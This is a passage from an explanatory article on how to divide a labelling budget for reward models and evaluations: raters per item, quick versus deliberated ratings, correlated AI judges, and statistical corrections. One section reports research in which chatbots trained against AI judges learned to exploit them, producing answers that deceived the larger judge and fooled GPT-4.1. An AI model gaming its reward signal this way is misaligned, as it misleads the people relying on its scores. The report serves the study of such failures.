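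A simulation in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, October 2026) supports the same conclusion. It used three collections of conversations in which three annotators had labelled the emotion in each utterance, and compared spreading a budget evenly over the utterances with collecting all three votes for some and none for the rest. Spreading the votes gave better forecasts of how annotators would label the next utterance in all 15 cases (five budgets for each collection), and the difference was statistically significant in 14. Forecasting labels is not the same as training a reward model, however, and the researchers don't offer the result as a universal rule.

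A separate test suggests why spreading labels over more items helps. In one collection, adding one annotator's label of an utterance to the forecast's inputs multiplied the probability it gave to another annotator's label of that utterance by a typical factor of 1.8. Adding a second label multiplied that probability by only a further 1.25.

All of this changes if new items are expensive. Someone may have to write each question, or a rater may have to read a long document before judging anything about it. If preparing an item costs *c* minutes and each rating takes *t* minutes, the formula gives the lowest error when

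*n* = √(*V* × *c* / (*U* × *t*))

With the earlier figures for two-minute ratings (*V* = 3.5 and *U* = 0.4), an item that takes two minutes to prepare should get three raters, and an item that takes twelve seconds should get one. Real differences in quality between items of the same type have the same effect as a larger *U*, so they reduce the best number of raters.

### Why testing a model can take many raters per item

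One mislabelled item does little damage in training. But many tests compare a model with people item by item before averaging the results, so an error in the human rating of an item can distort the comparison for that item.

Suppose a test measures how far a model's scores are from the average human score. Model A always gives the average score of a large population of raters, and model B is always half a point too high. Individual ratings have a mean squared error of 3.5 and follow a bell curve. With one rater per item, A appears to be off by 1.49 points on average and B by 1.55, because the rater's own error is much larger than the difference between the models. With 25 raters per item, the figures are 0.30 and 0.53. The true gap between the models is 0.5, but the test measures a gap of 0.05 with one rater and 0.23 with 25. Adding items makes the estimate of 0.05 more precise but doesn't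 bring it closer to 0.5.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, used simulated ratings fitted to real datasets to compare two simulated models, one that matched the human ratings and one that was slightly worse. For many common measures, five to ten ratings per item were too few to detect the difference reliably. With the total number of ratings fixed, collecting as many as 100 per item could give more reproducible results than spreading them over more items with fewer ratings each.

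The best number of raters per item depends on what the test measures. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real ratings instead of simulating them. On 350 conversations that 123 people all rated for safety, the cheapest reliable test of how well a model matched the spread of human opinion used 40 to 100 raters per item. On a set of social media comments, the cheapest test of whether a model matched the most common label used one rater per item.

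Pandita and colleagues also found that ignoring who gave each rating makes a test look more reliable than it is. In the comments dataset, the same people rated batches of twenty comments. Accounting for this raised the number of ratings needed to test accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

However, Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, cite a result by Dorner and Hardt that, under particular assumptions about comparisons with two possible labels, labelling more items can be better than collecting repeated labels if the budget is large enough. A buyer therefore needs to choose the measure before dividing a test budget, rather than assume that the division that worked for training will also work for testing.

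### A budget of 1,000 hours

Minutes per rating are harder to choose, because extra minutes may reduce shared error as well as private error. A thousand hours buys 30,000 two-minute ratings or 3,000 twenty-minute judgments. If each goes to a different item, the error of the resulting reward model is roughly

error = *F* + *d* × *v*/*L*

Here *F* is the feature-linked error, which remains however many labels are collected, *v* is the variance per label, *L* is the number of labels, and *d* measures how much the network has to learn from them. For a score that is a weighted sum of features, *d* is the number of weights to estimate, and the second term is the standard result for fitting them by least squares. A network already trained on a lot of text has far less to learn from the labels than its billions of weights would suggest, so the calculation here assumes that *d* is 300.

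The second term is 300 × 3.5/30,000 = 0.035 for the quick ratings, which have a variance of 3.5, and 300 × 0.9/3,000 = 0.090 for the deliberated judgments, which have a variance of 0.9. The quick ratings therefore give the better reward model only if their feature-linked error exceeds that of the deliberated judgments by less than 0.055. If deliberation removed feature-linked error completely, the quick ratings would still give the better model as long as the typical undeserved bonus from hurried raters stayed below 0.23 points on a ten-point scale.

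The general rule uses the minutes per label, *t*, and the total paid minutes, *T*:

tolerable extra *F* = *d* × (*v*ₛₗₒ𝓌 × *t*ₛₗₒ𝓌 − *v*ᵩᵤᵢ𝒸ₖ × *t*ᵩᵤᵢ𝒸ₖ)/*T*

The limit on the quick ratings' extra feature-linked error is the variance of a deliberated judgment times its length in minutes, minus the same product for a quick rating, all multiplied by *d*/*T*. Here the products are 0.9 × 20 = 18 and 3.5 × 2 = 7, so the limit is again 300 × 11/60,000 = 0.055. If twenty minutes of deliberation reduced the variance to 0.35, the products would be equal and the limit would be zero.

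The total *T* is in the denominator, so doubling the budget halves the tolerance. Suppose the feature-linked error is 0.10 for quick ratings and 0.02 for deliberated judgments, a difference of 0.08:

| Paid hours | Tolerable extra *F* | Error, quick ratings | Error, deliberated judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.110 | 0.170 | 0.200 |
| 1,000 | 0.055 | 0.135 | 0.110 |
| 2,000 | 0.028 | 0.118 | 0.065 |
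| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.104 | 0.029 |

Deliberation becomes the better choice at a budget of about 690 hours, so a small buyer can be right to use quick ratings for the same task on which a large buyer is right to use deliberation.

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) found this pattern in an experiment with the same ten-to-one price ratio. They trained a language model on questions with known answers, using either correct labels or cheap ones from a much smaller model. Buying only cheap labels worked best with a budget worth up to 64 correct labels. Buying only correct labels worked best with a budget worth 1,024 or more, and a mixture worked best in between. The small model's mistakes may be spread differently from those of hurried people.

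They also found weak evidence that eliciting a larger model's existing knowledge takes fewer labels. This makes *d* smaller in the formula, which lowers the tolerance for feature-linked error. As models improve, deliberation may therefore become worthwhile at smaller budgets.

Experience with large preference datasets also suggests that volume alone stops helping. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs to a small initial set hardly improved a reward model, while adding checked pairs improved it steadily. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on only 290,000 of the checked pairs, beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion. The human labels took between ten seconds and five minutes each, so this comparison of checked and unchecked data does not show whether slow raters do better than fast ones.

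### When the break-even figure changes

The figure of 0.055 depends on several assumptions: new items cost nothing, all raters earn the same hourly pay, and people who deliberate would agree apart from their mistakes. Changing one at a time gives:

| Change | Tolerable extra *F* at 1,000 hours |
|---|---|
| None | 0.055 |
| Each item costs 2 minutes to prepare | 0.029 |
| Each item costs 5 minutes to prepare | None: deliberation wins even with equal *F* |
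| Deliberating raters earn twice as much per hour | 0.145 |
| Raters' values differ, with a mean square of 1.5 | 0.190 |
| The network has a tenth as much to learn (*d* = 30) | 0.006 |

Preparation costs hurt quick ratings because the buyer pays them 30,000 times instead of 3,000. Differences in raters' values favour quick ratings because they add the same variance to every label, quick or deliberated.

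A project that uses one rater per item can still need many raters overall. The Skywork project had fewer than twenty trained annotators. If raters' individual preferences for long answers have a mean square of 0.25, averaging over twenty raters reduces it to 0.25/20, or 0.0125, and collecting more labels from the same people doesn't reduce it further. With two hundred raters it would be about 0.001.

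The formula is also too optimistic when there are not many more labels than things to learn, which matters most for deliberated judgments in small budgets. In a large project, the network may keep learning finer distinctions as labels accumulate, so *d* grows too. If the second term then shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, doubling the budget lowers the tolerance by about 30% instead of 50%. The tolerance still falls as the budget grows, but the budget at which deliberation becomes worthwhile could be much larger.

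Finally, a buyer needs raters to spend as many minutes on the work as the formula assumes. The lawyers who compared legal documents took a median of 1.9 minutes, although the instructions suggested a limit of twenty. A buyer who paid them for twenty minutes would have paid for deliberated judgments and received quick ratings.

### AI judges as the cheapest quick raters

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to judge answers. A model can give so many verdicts that the second term of the formula almost vanishes. The usefulness of AI judges then depends on the errors they share.

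Kohli's nine AI judges were worth 2.2 independent ones, and five of them were already worth 1.96. On the main dataset, the majority vote of all nine was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two other datasets the best judge beat the panel, 84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%. Using judges from different companies did little to prevent correlation, since the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined judges from two companies. No stable way of weighting the votes closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and what independent judges would achieve.

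Kohli estimates that a panel of ten human annotators would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones on the same data. This comparison favours people, because the majority view of such annotators was used as the correct answer.

Panels with more judges are hardly better. The 32 judges that Li and colleagues tested were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.2 by the same measure. The panel reproduced the spread of human answers to each question about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 people chosen at random, depending on the dataset. Replacing one or two of the strongest models in a small panel with weaker ones made the panel more varied and slightly more accurate, because the strong models mostly duplicated one another.

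Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench and 300 pairs from a safety dataset:

| Panel | Independent judges it is worth (RewardBench) | Majority right, RewardBench | Majority right, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Five small open models | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
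| Those five and six leading models | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

The three leading models were individually right 92% of the time on RewardBench, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The mixed panel was equivalent to far more independent judges. It got seven fewer RewardBench pairs right than the three leading models and ten more safety pairs right, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. As with the thirty quick human raters, the effective number of judges doesn't measure how good each judge is.

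When AI judges all disagree with people, the people are sometimes wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language models on 84 cases where a cheap specialised judge had made a confident error, meaning that it disagreed with the human label. The models repeated the error in 242 of 252 verdicts, about twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. One explanation in the paper is that the written criterion clearly supported one answer and the human label gave another. Collecting more AI verdicts can't settle whether the AI judges or the human labels are right.

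A modest amount of human data can be more useful than extra AI votes. *LLMAdBench* (2026) concerns people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers. In it, a single small model trained on human preferences matched the human labels more often than the majority vote of eight AI judges did, by 2.7 percentage points on one set of results and 5.3 on another.

Researchers have also worked out how to divide a fixed number of AI verdicts among answers. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) gives more verdicts to answers whose repeated verdicts vary most, and *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the problem to judges with different prices. These methods use a budget efficiently to reduce variance. But if a judge always overrates long answers, its verdicts may hardly vary, and a rule based on variance would not select them for checking.

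### More verdicts or longer reasoning

Developers can also use AI judges to compare many quick judgments directly with a few slow ones. They can divide a fixed number of tokens among several short verdicts or use them all on one long piece of reasoning.

Experiments on problems with checkable answers have given conflicting results on whether several attempts work better than one longer one. *L1* (2025) reports that on mathematics, voting among several attempts was almost always worse than longer reasoning with the same number of tokens. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that with 16,000 tokens, several parallel attempts gave about 22% higher accuracy than telling a model to keep thinking. The results may differ because the models in *L1* had been trained to control the length of their reasoning, while those in the second paper were told to continue after they would have stopped.

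Step-by-step reasoning seems to have a clearer advantage on tasks with many dependent steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a model carried out a long series of operations. Taking a majority vote over short answers made it only slightly more reliable, and fell well short of step-by-step reasoning with the same number of tokens. Voting can't produce a correct answer if every short attempt skips a necessary step.

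An elaborate judging procedure can be less accurate than repeating a simple one. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared ways of checking 300 claims against fixed evidence. A "tribunal", in which one model played several roles, used about 17,200 tokens per claim and was right on 164 claims. A vote among five readings by the same model used about 18,700 tokens per claim and was right on 196. The vote gained only ten correct verdicts over a single reading, which was right on 186. All five readings agreed on 200 claims, which left little for the vote to correct.

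Sometimes reasoning makes hardly any difference. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), AI judges classified the accuracy of answers correctly 96.5% of the time with the default amount of reasoning and 96.4% with a low amount. On ambiguous cases, they were correct 64.2% and 64.5% of the time. In Kohli's experiment, step-by-step reasoning made the nine judges' errors more alike. The panel went from being equivalent to 2.2 independent judges to 1.9, and its accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

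Reasoning helped more when the judge had to notice that something was missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested whether AI judges could tell complete clinical notes from notes that left out a fact. A judge scored 0.570 with no reasoning and 0.670 with a large reasoning budget. Asking a separate short question about each fact raised the score to 0.786 without extended reasoning. People had similar difficulty spotting images without a dog. A list of specific things to check might also help human raters more than extra minutes with a general question, though the clinical-notes experiment didn't test people.

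A judge's accuracy on a fixed test can also fail to predict what happens when a chatbot trains against it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger one, some answering at once and others reasoning first. Both kinds agreed with the larger judge almost equally well. But chatbots trained against the quick judges soon learned to exploit them, so the quick judges gave them higher and higher scores while the larger judge's scores fell.

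Chatbots trained against the reasoning judges kept scoring well with the larger judge, and judges that reasoned for longer produced higher-scoring chatbots. But some of those scores came from answers that deceived the larger judge, and similar answers also fooled another model, GPT-4.1, on a public benchmark. The extra reasoning had protected against the quick judges' flaws, but chatbots could still exploit flaws that the reasoning judges shared with the model they had learned from.

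## Correcting many quick ratings with a few deliberated ones

A buyer can also pay for both kinds of judgment, using quick ratings to cover many items cheaply and deliberated judgments of a small random sample of those items to estimate how far off the quick ratings are. The methods below use the deliberated judgments to correct the quick ones, whereas Keck and Tang averaged the two in their mixed crowds.

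### The basic correction

Suppose a buyer wants to know what average score deliberating raters would give a chatbot's recipes. The estimate is

(average quick rating of all items) + (average of deliberated minus quick ratings in the random sample)

For example, quick ratings of 24,000 recipes might average 7.0. In a random sample of 600 recipes, the quick ratings average 7.1 and the deliberated judgments 6.3. The deliberated judgments are 0.8 lower on average, so the estimated deliberated average for all 24,000 recipes is 7.0 − 0.8 = 6.2. The sampled recipes seem slightly better than the rest, but this hardly affects the estimate, because the correction compares two ratings of the same recipe.

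This removes shared error because, if *μ* is the average that deliberating raters would give and *b* is the average error that hurry adds, then with enough ratings the quick average approaches *μ* + *b* and the average difference approaches −*b*, so their sum approaches *μ*. The correction works for any size of *b*, even if its cause is unknown. But if deliberating raters share a mistake, as the philosophers may have done when their answers depended on the wording, that mistake remains in *μ*.

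### How closely quick ratings must track deliberated ones

The correction comes from a small sample, so it adds random error of its own. With *N* quick ratings and *n* items that also get a deliberated judgment,

mean squared error ≈ (variance of quick ratings)/*N* + (variance of the differences)/*n*

The budget of 1,000 hours covers either 3,000 twenty-minute judgments or 24,000 two-minute ratings plus 600 twenty-minute judgments. Suppose the variance across items, including real differences in quality, is 7 for quick ratings and 6 for deliberated judgments. The 3,000 deliberated judgments alone then give an error of 6/3,000 = 0.0020.

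If the differences have a variance of 0.9, the error of the mix is 7/24,000 + 0.9/600 = 0.0018, slightly better. If they have a variance of 5, it is 0.0086, more than four times as large as with deliberation alone. The two designs break even at a variance of about 1.0, which requires a correlation of 0.92 between quick and deliberated ratings. (When the 600 items are among the 24,000, the exact errors are slightly lower, 0.0017 and 0.0084.)

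Single quick ratings will rarely track deliberated ones that closely. In the earlier example with a ten-point scale, a two-minute rating had a total error of 4.0 and a twenty-minute judgment 1.0. If different people make the two ratings and their errors are unrelated, the difference between the ratings has a variance of 5.0.

But deliberating on only one item in forty is also a poor way to spend the money. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out the best share of items to send to the expensive rater:

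share = √((*c*/*C*) × *M*/(*V* − *M*))

Here *c* and *C* are the prices of a cheap and an expensive rating, *V* is the variance of the expensive ratings, and *M* is the mean squared difference between the two kinds (the same as the variance of the differences if they average zero). For the 1,000-hour budget, the formula gives:

| Variance of the differences | Error with 600 deliberated items | Best share to deliberate on | Error with the best share |
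|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0018 | 13% (1,700 of 12,900) | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 0.0036 | 22% (2,100 of 9,300) | 0.0014 |
| 4 | 0.0070 | 45% (2,450 of 5,500) | 0.0020 |
| 5 | 0.0086 | 71% (2,600 of 3,700) | 0.0022 |

Deliberation alone gives 0.0020, so at these prices quick ratings are worth adding only if the variance of the differences is below about 4, and they save a lot only if it is well below 4. A buyer can reduce this variance by averaging several quick ratings of each item or by using the predictions of a model trained on all the quick ratings, since both contain less private error than a single rating.

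In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4's answers beat those of Claude 2.1. To get within about five percentage points, they needed 40% of the budget that the expensive rater alone would have required. However, both raters were AI models, and the cheap one had learned to imitate the expensive one. The researchers also took their settings from comparisons of other chatbots, and the improvement was smaller when they estimated the settings from the first 200 items instead.

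### Predicting slow judgments from fast ones

The research organization Ought and researchers at Oxford ran the closest test with people. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* explains that one slow judgment can take five hours of research, so the project's idea was to collect a few slow judgments and many quick ones, then train a model on both to predict the slow ones. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) reports the results.

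The volunteers gave the probability that a statement was true. Some statements, such as one that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, required a rough estimate, and people were not allowed to look up the answer. They had 15 seconds for a first answer, 60 more to revise it and another 180 to revise it again, so the slow answer came after at most 255 seconds. Other statements were claims by American politicians, which people could research online. For these, the fast answer was due after 30 seconds, the medium one after 120 and the slow one after 480.

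The researchers collected 18,577 judgments on 2,379 estimation questions and 7,974 on 1,769 political claims. To imitate a buyer who pays mostly for quick answers, they removed most of the slow judgments from the training data and tried to predict other slow judgments that they had set aside. The table gives the mean squared error of one of the two best methods, a regression that pools everyone's answers to the same question:

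| Slow judgments kept for training | Estimation questions | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| About 10% | 0.107 | 0.126 |
| About 3% | 0.114 | 0.127 |
| None: always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |

With only 3% of the slow judgments, the method kept 60% of its advantage over always predicting 50% for estimation questions, and about 70% for political claims. This is encouraging for people who collect quick ratings, but the advantage on political claims was small to begin with. The researchers also did not test whether spending the same time on slow judgments alone would have worked better.

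Evans and colleagues concluded that their data were unlikely to be a good test. Slow answers were more accurate than fast ones, but the difference was smaller than they had hoped. If fast and slow answers are nearly the same, predicting one from the other is easy and is weak evidence about cases where deliberation changes people's minds. The study's design may have made the answers more similar. People could stop early, so some "slow" answers took only 30 seconds, and each person revised an answer they had already given, which may have encouraged them to stick to it.

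The researchers also couldn't reliably distinguish differences between people from noise, and with fewer than 2,500 questions per task, their models learned little from the questions' wording. The regression ignored the wording, so it could predict slow answers only to questions that somebody had already answered, whereas a reward model has to score answers nobody has rated. Evans and colleagues recommended tasks that need more research and in which each extra bit of work improves the answer a little.

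### Response time as extra information

The time a rater takes to choose can also be informative, and recording it costs almost nothing. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a model from psychology in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it favours one of them strongly enough. The larger the difference in value, the sooner that happens. If *r* is the difference, then in suitable units

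P(choosing the better option) = 1/(1 + exp(−2*r*))

average decision time = tanh(*r*)/*r*

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry formula with the scores on a different scale. Under this formula, choices give little information about how strong a strong preference is. When *r* rises from 3 to 6, the share choosing the better option rises from 99.8% to more than 99.99%, and a buyer would need more than a thousand votes to notice the difference. But the average decision time halves, from 0.33 to 0.17. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for simple reward models, the error from learning from choices alone grows exponentially with the strength of preferences, and that adding response times makes it grow far more slowly. Their tests used simulated data and partly simulated data about images.

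Response times could also help when raters want different things. Suppose 70 people prefer answer A by 1 unit and 30 prefer answer B by 4. A gets about 62% of the votes, although B has the higher average value. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to estimate that average. Response times can't settle the moral question of whether a strong minority preference should outweigh a mild majority one.

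Real response times have been less useful. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares times only within groups, such as one annotator's choices, because some people are faster than others. With simulated times, the method matched standard training with 61% to 83% of the data. With real times from 227 annotators comparing chatbot answers, it performed poorly. The annotators had also recorded reasons and other details, which may have obscured how long they took to decide. Long answers add another obstacle, since reading them can easily take longer than choosing between them.

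Agreement among four annotators worked better as a sign of a strong preference. Using it raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the standard test, by 3.0 percentage points and let the model match standard training with about 30% fewer pairs. But it requires four labels per pair, which cost more than a timestamp.

Even a perfect measure of preference strength wouldn't detect errors that raters share, because people who quickly fall for a tempting wrong answer look the same on it as people with a strong and well-founded preference.

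### Correcting a reward model

A reward model is harder to correct than an average. If hurried raters overrate long answers as much as they underrate short ones, the average difference between quick and deliberated ratings is zero, and the basic correction leaves both errors in place. The correction has to depend on features of the answers, such as length.

In the earlier example with 1,000 hours, quick ratings alone gave a reward model with an error of 0.135, and deliberated judgments alone gave 0.110. A buyer could instead combine the two by training the model on 24,000 quick ratings, comparing its scores with 600 deliberated judgments, and fitting corrections for ten features such as length and confidence. The random error would be 300 × 3.5/24,000 = 0.044 from the quick ratings and 10 × 0.9/600 = 0.015 from the corrections. Adding the 0.02 of feature-linked error that remains after deliberation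 brings the total to 0.079, which is lower than with either method alone. But this assumes that the ten features cover everything that misleads hurried raters, since the corrections wouldn't remove bias linked to a feature the buyer didn't think of.

*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids having to name the features. Training adjusts a network in many small steps, and a batch of labels determines the direction of each step. The researchers calculate this direction separately from trusted labels, from quick labels on the same items, and from quick labels on many other items. Comparing the first two directions shows how the quick labels distort the step.

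Correcting the whole distortion removes the bias on average, but it makes each step noisy when trusted labels are scarce. Frankel and colleagues prove that no number of cheap labels can reduce this noise below a floor set by the number of trusted ones. *ABC-Align* therefore accepts some bias in return for less noise. With unlimited cheap labels, the best fraction of the bias to remove is

*a* = *B*²/(*B*² + *S*/*n*)

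where *B* is the size of the bias, *n* is the number of trusted labels, and *S* is the part of their variance that the cheap labels can't account for. (This *S* is not the shared error of the earlier formulas.) Suppose *S* is 4 and there are 100 trusted labels. The method should then remove 96% of a bias of 1 but only 20% of a bias of 0.1, because correcting the small bias would add more error than it removes. With 10,000 trusted labels, it should remove 96% of the small bias too. In practice, nobody knows *B*, so the method adjusts the fraction during training.

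Most of the experiments simulated cheap labels by reversing correct ones at random, and errors of that kind largely average out anyway. A more relevant test took the cheap labels from small AI models that favoured particular styles, such as long or heavily formatted answers. Trusted labels covered 5% of the training pairs, and the table gives the accuracy of the resulting reward models:

| Cheap labeller's agreement with people | Trusted labels only | Both, uncorrected | Both, fully corrected | *ABC-Align* |
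|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% (an untrained scorer) | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling the labels without correction made results worse when the cheap labeller was inaccurate, and both corrections prevented this. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) also found that correcting AI labels with a small human-labelled set works better than pooling the two.

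The last row is puzzling, however, because *ABC-Align* did five points better than training on trusted labels alone, even though the cheap labels agreed with people no more often than chance. Some of its advantage may therefore come from steadier training rather than from information in the cheap labels. The reward-model experiments also used a small language model and trained only its final scoring layer. The paper does not compare hurried people with deliberating ones.

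Frankel and colleagues also cite a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that when an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it tests, unbiased correction can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed.

### Sending people to the likely mistakes

Another approach is to direct human effort to the quick labels that are probably wrong. In *RLTHF* (2025), Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues use an AI model to label every pair, then train a reward model on those labels. They rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label, so labels that contradict the general pattern end up at the bottom.

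The method automatically reverses the labels at the very bottom and sends the pairs just above them to people. It then trains a new reward model on the human labels and the AI labels near the top, and repeats the process. Each human label counts four times in training, so that the far more numerous AI labels don't drown it out.

Xu and colleagues tested this on the public Anthropic comparisons that Wu used and on OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries. With human labels for 6% of the Anthropic pairs, accuracy rose from 74.7% for the AI labeller to 89.6%. With 7% of the summary pairs, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. The gain per human label was 15.9 times as large as with randomly chosen pairs on the first dataset and 5.3 times on the second. Chatbots trained on the resulting labels did slightly better than those trained entirely on the human labels, according to an AI judge.

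These savings are probably too optimistic for real human labels. Rather than collect new labels, the researchers trained a reward model on the original human ones, reversed the 25% of Anthropic labels and 20% of summary labels that conflicted with its predictions, and treated the result as the human standard. They did this because the original labels contain many mistakes, and a chatbot trained on the altered labels performed better. But because a reward model helped create this standard, another reward model could probably learn it more easily. If the original raters favoured length, the reversals may also have made that preference more consistent.

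It is also unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the right pairs. When Xu and colleagues gave human labels no extra weight and stopped filtering out doubtful AI labels, five rounds of targeted human labelling raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.8% on the Anthropic data. They don't mention weighting or filtering when they describe the random comparison. A fairer test would weight and filter the labels the same way in both conditions and change only how the pairs are chosen.

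### Why the sample must include randomly chosen items

Targeted checking works if mistakes stand out, but a consistent bias can hide them. If an AI labeller always favours the longer answer, the reward model learns to do the same, and the affected pairs appear reliable and rank near the top. Xu and colleagues ask people to check a few of the top pairs for serious misunderstandings, but these make up less than 0.1% of the data.

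Choosing items on which quick raters disagree has the same weakness. Suppose hurried people rate 1,000 answers, agreeing on 700 and disagreeing on 300. Of the 700, 140 contain an invented date that nearly everyone missed, and each of these scores one point too high. The quick ratings of all the other answers are right on average, so the overall average is 0.14 points too high. A buyer who deliberates only on the 300 disputed answers finds an average difference of zero between the quick and deliberated ratings, and so doesn't correct the error.

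The buyer can still favour disputed answers, as long as every answer has some chance of selection. If disputed answers have a 30% chance and the others a 10% chance, people deliberate on about 90 disputed answers and 70 others. About 14 of the 70 contain an invented date. To make up for the unequal chances, the buyer divides each difference by the answer's chance of selection, so each of these 14 counts ten times. Together they contribute −140 points, or −0.14 per answer across all 1,000, which is the right correction.

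*Active Statistical Inference* (2024) uses this kind of weighting and is more likely to select items on which a model is uncertain. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the best probability of selecting an item is proportional to the typical size of the difference between quick and deliberated ratings of similar items, up to a maximum of 100%. Disagreement among quick raters can be a poor guide to that difference, because it reflects only the errors that vary from rater to rater.

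A poor guide to which items to select can make the estimate worse than a plain random sample would, according to *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025). An item with a 1% chance of selection counts a hundred times if it is selected, so a large error on it can distort the whole estimate. Even a reasonable guide may add little. On two of the datasets that Angelopoulos and colleagues tested, choosing items by estimated uncertainty was only slightly better than choosing the same share at random.

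Another option is to have people label every item but vary how many people see each one. *CropReward* (2026) does this for 106,995 pairs of cropped photographs. Five AI judges vote on each pair, and their agreement determines how many people assess it. People provide all the final labels without seeing the votes, which protects against errors peculiar to the AI judges, even unanimous ones, but not against errors that the human annotators share.

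The choice of items also affects whose preferences the system learns. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) collects human labels for a limited number of selected comparisons, uses AI labels for the rest, and judges the result by how well it represents different groups of users. If AI labels reflect the majority's preferences well and a minority's badly, a correction based on the overall average can look accurate while misrepresenting the minority. Detecting this requires deliberated judgments from each group on randomly chosen items.
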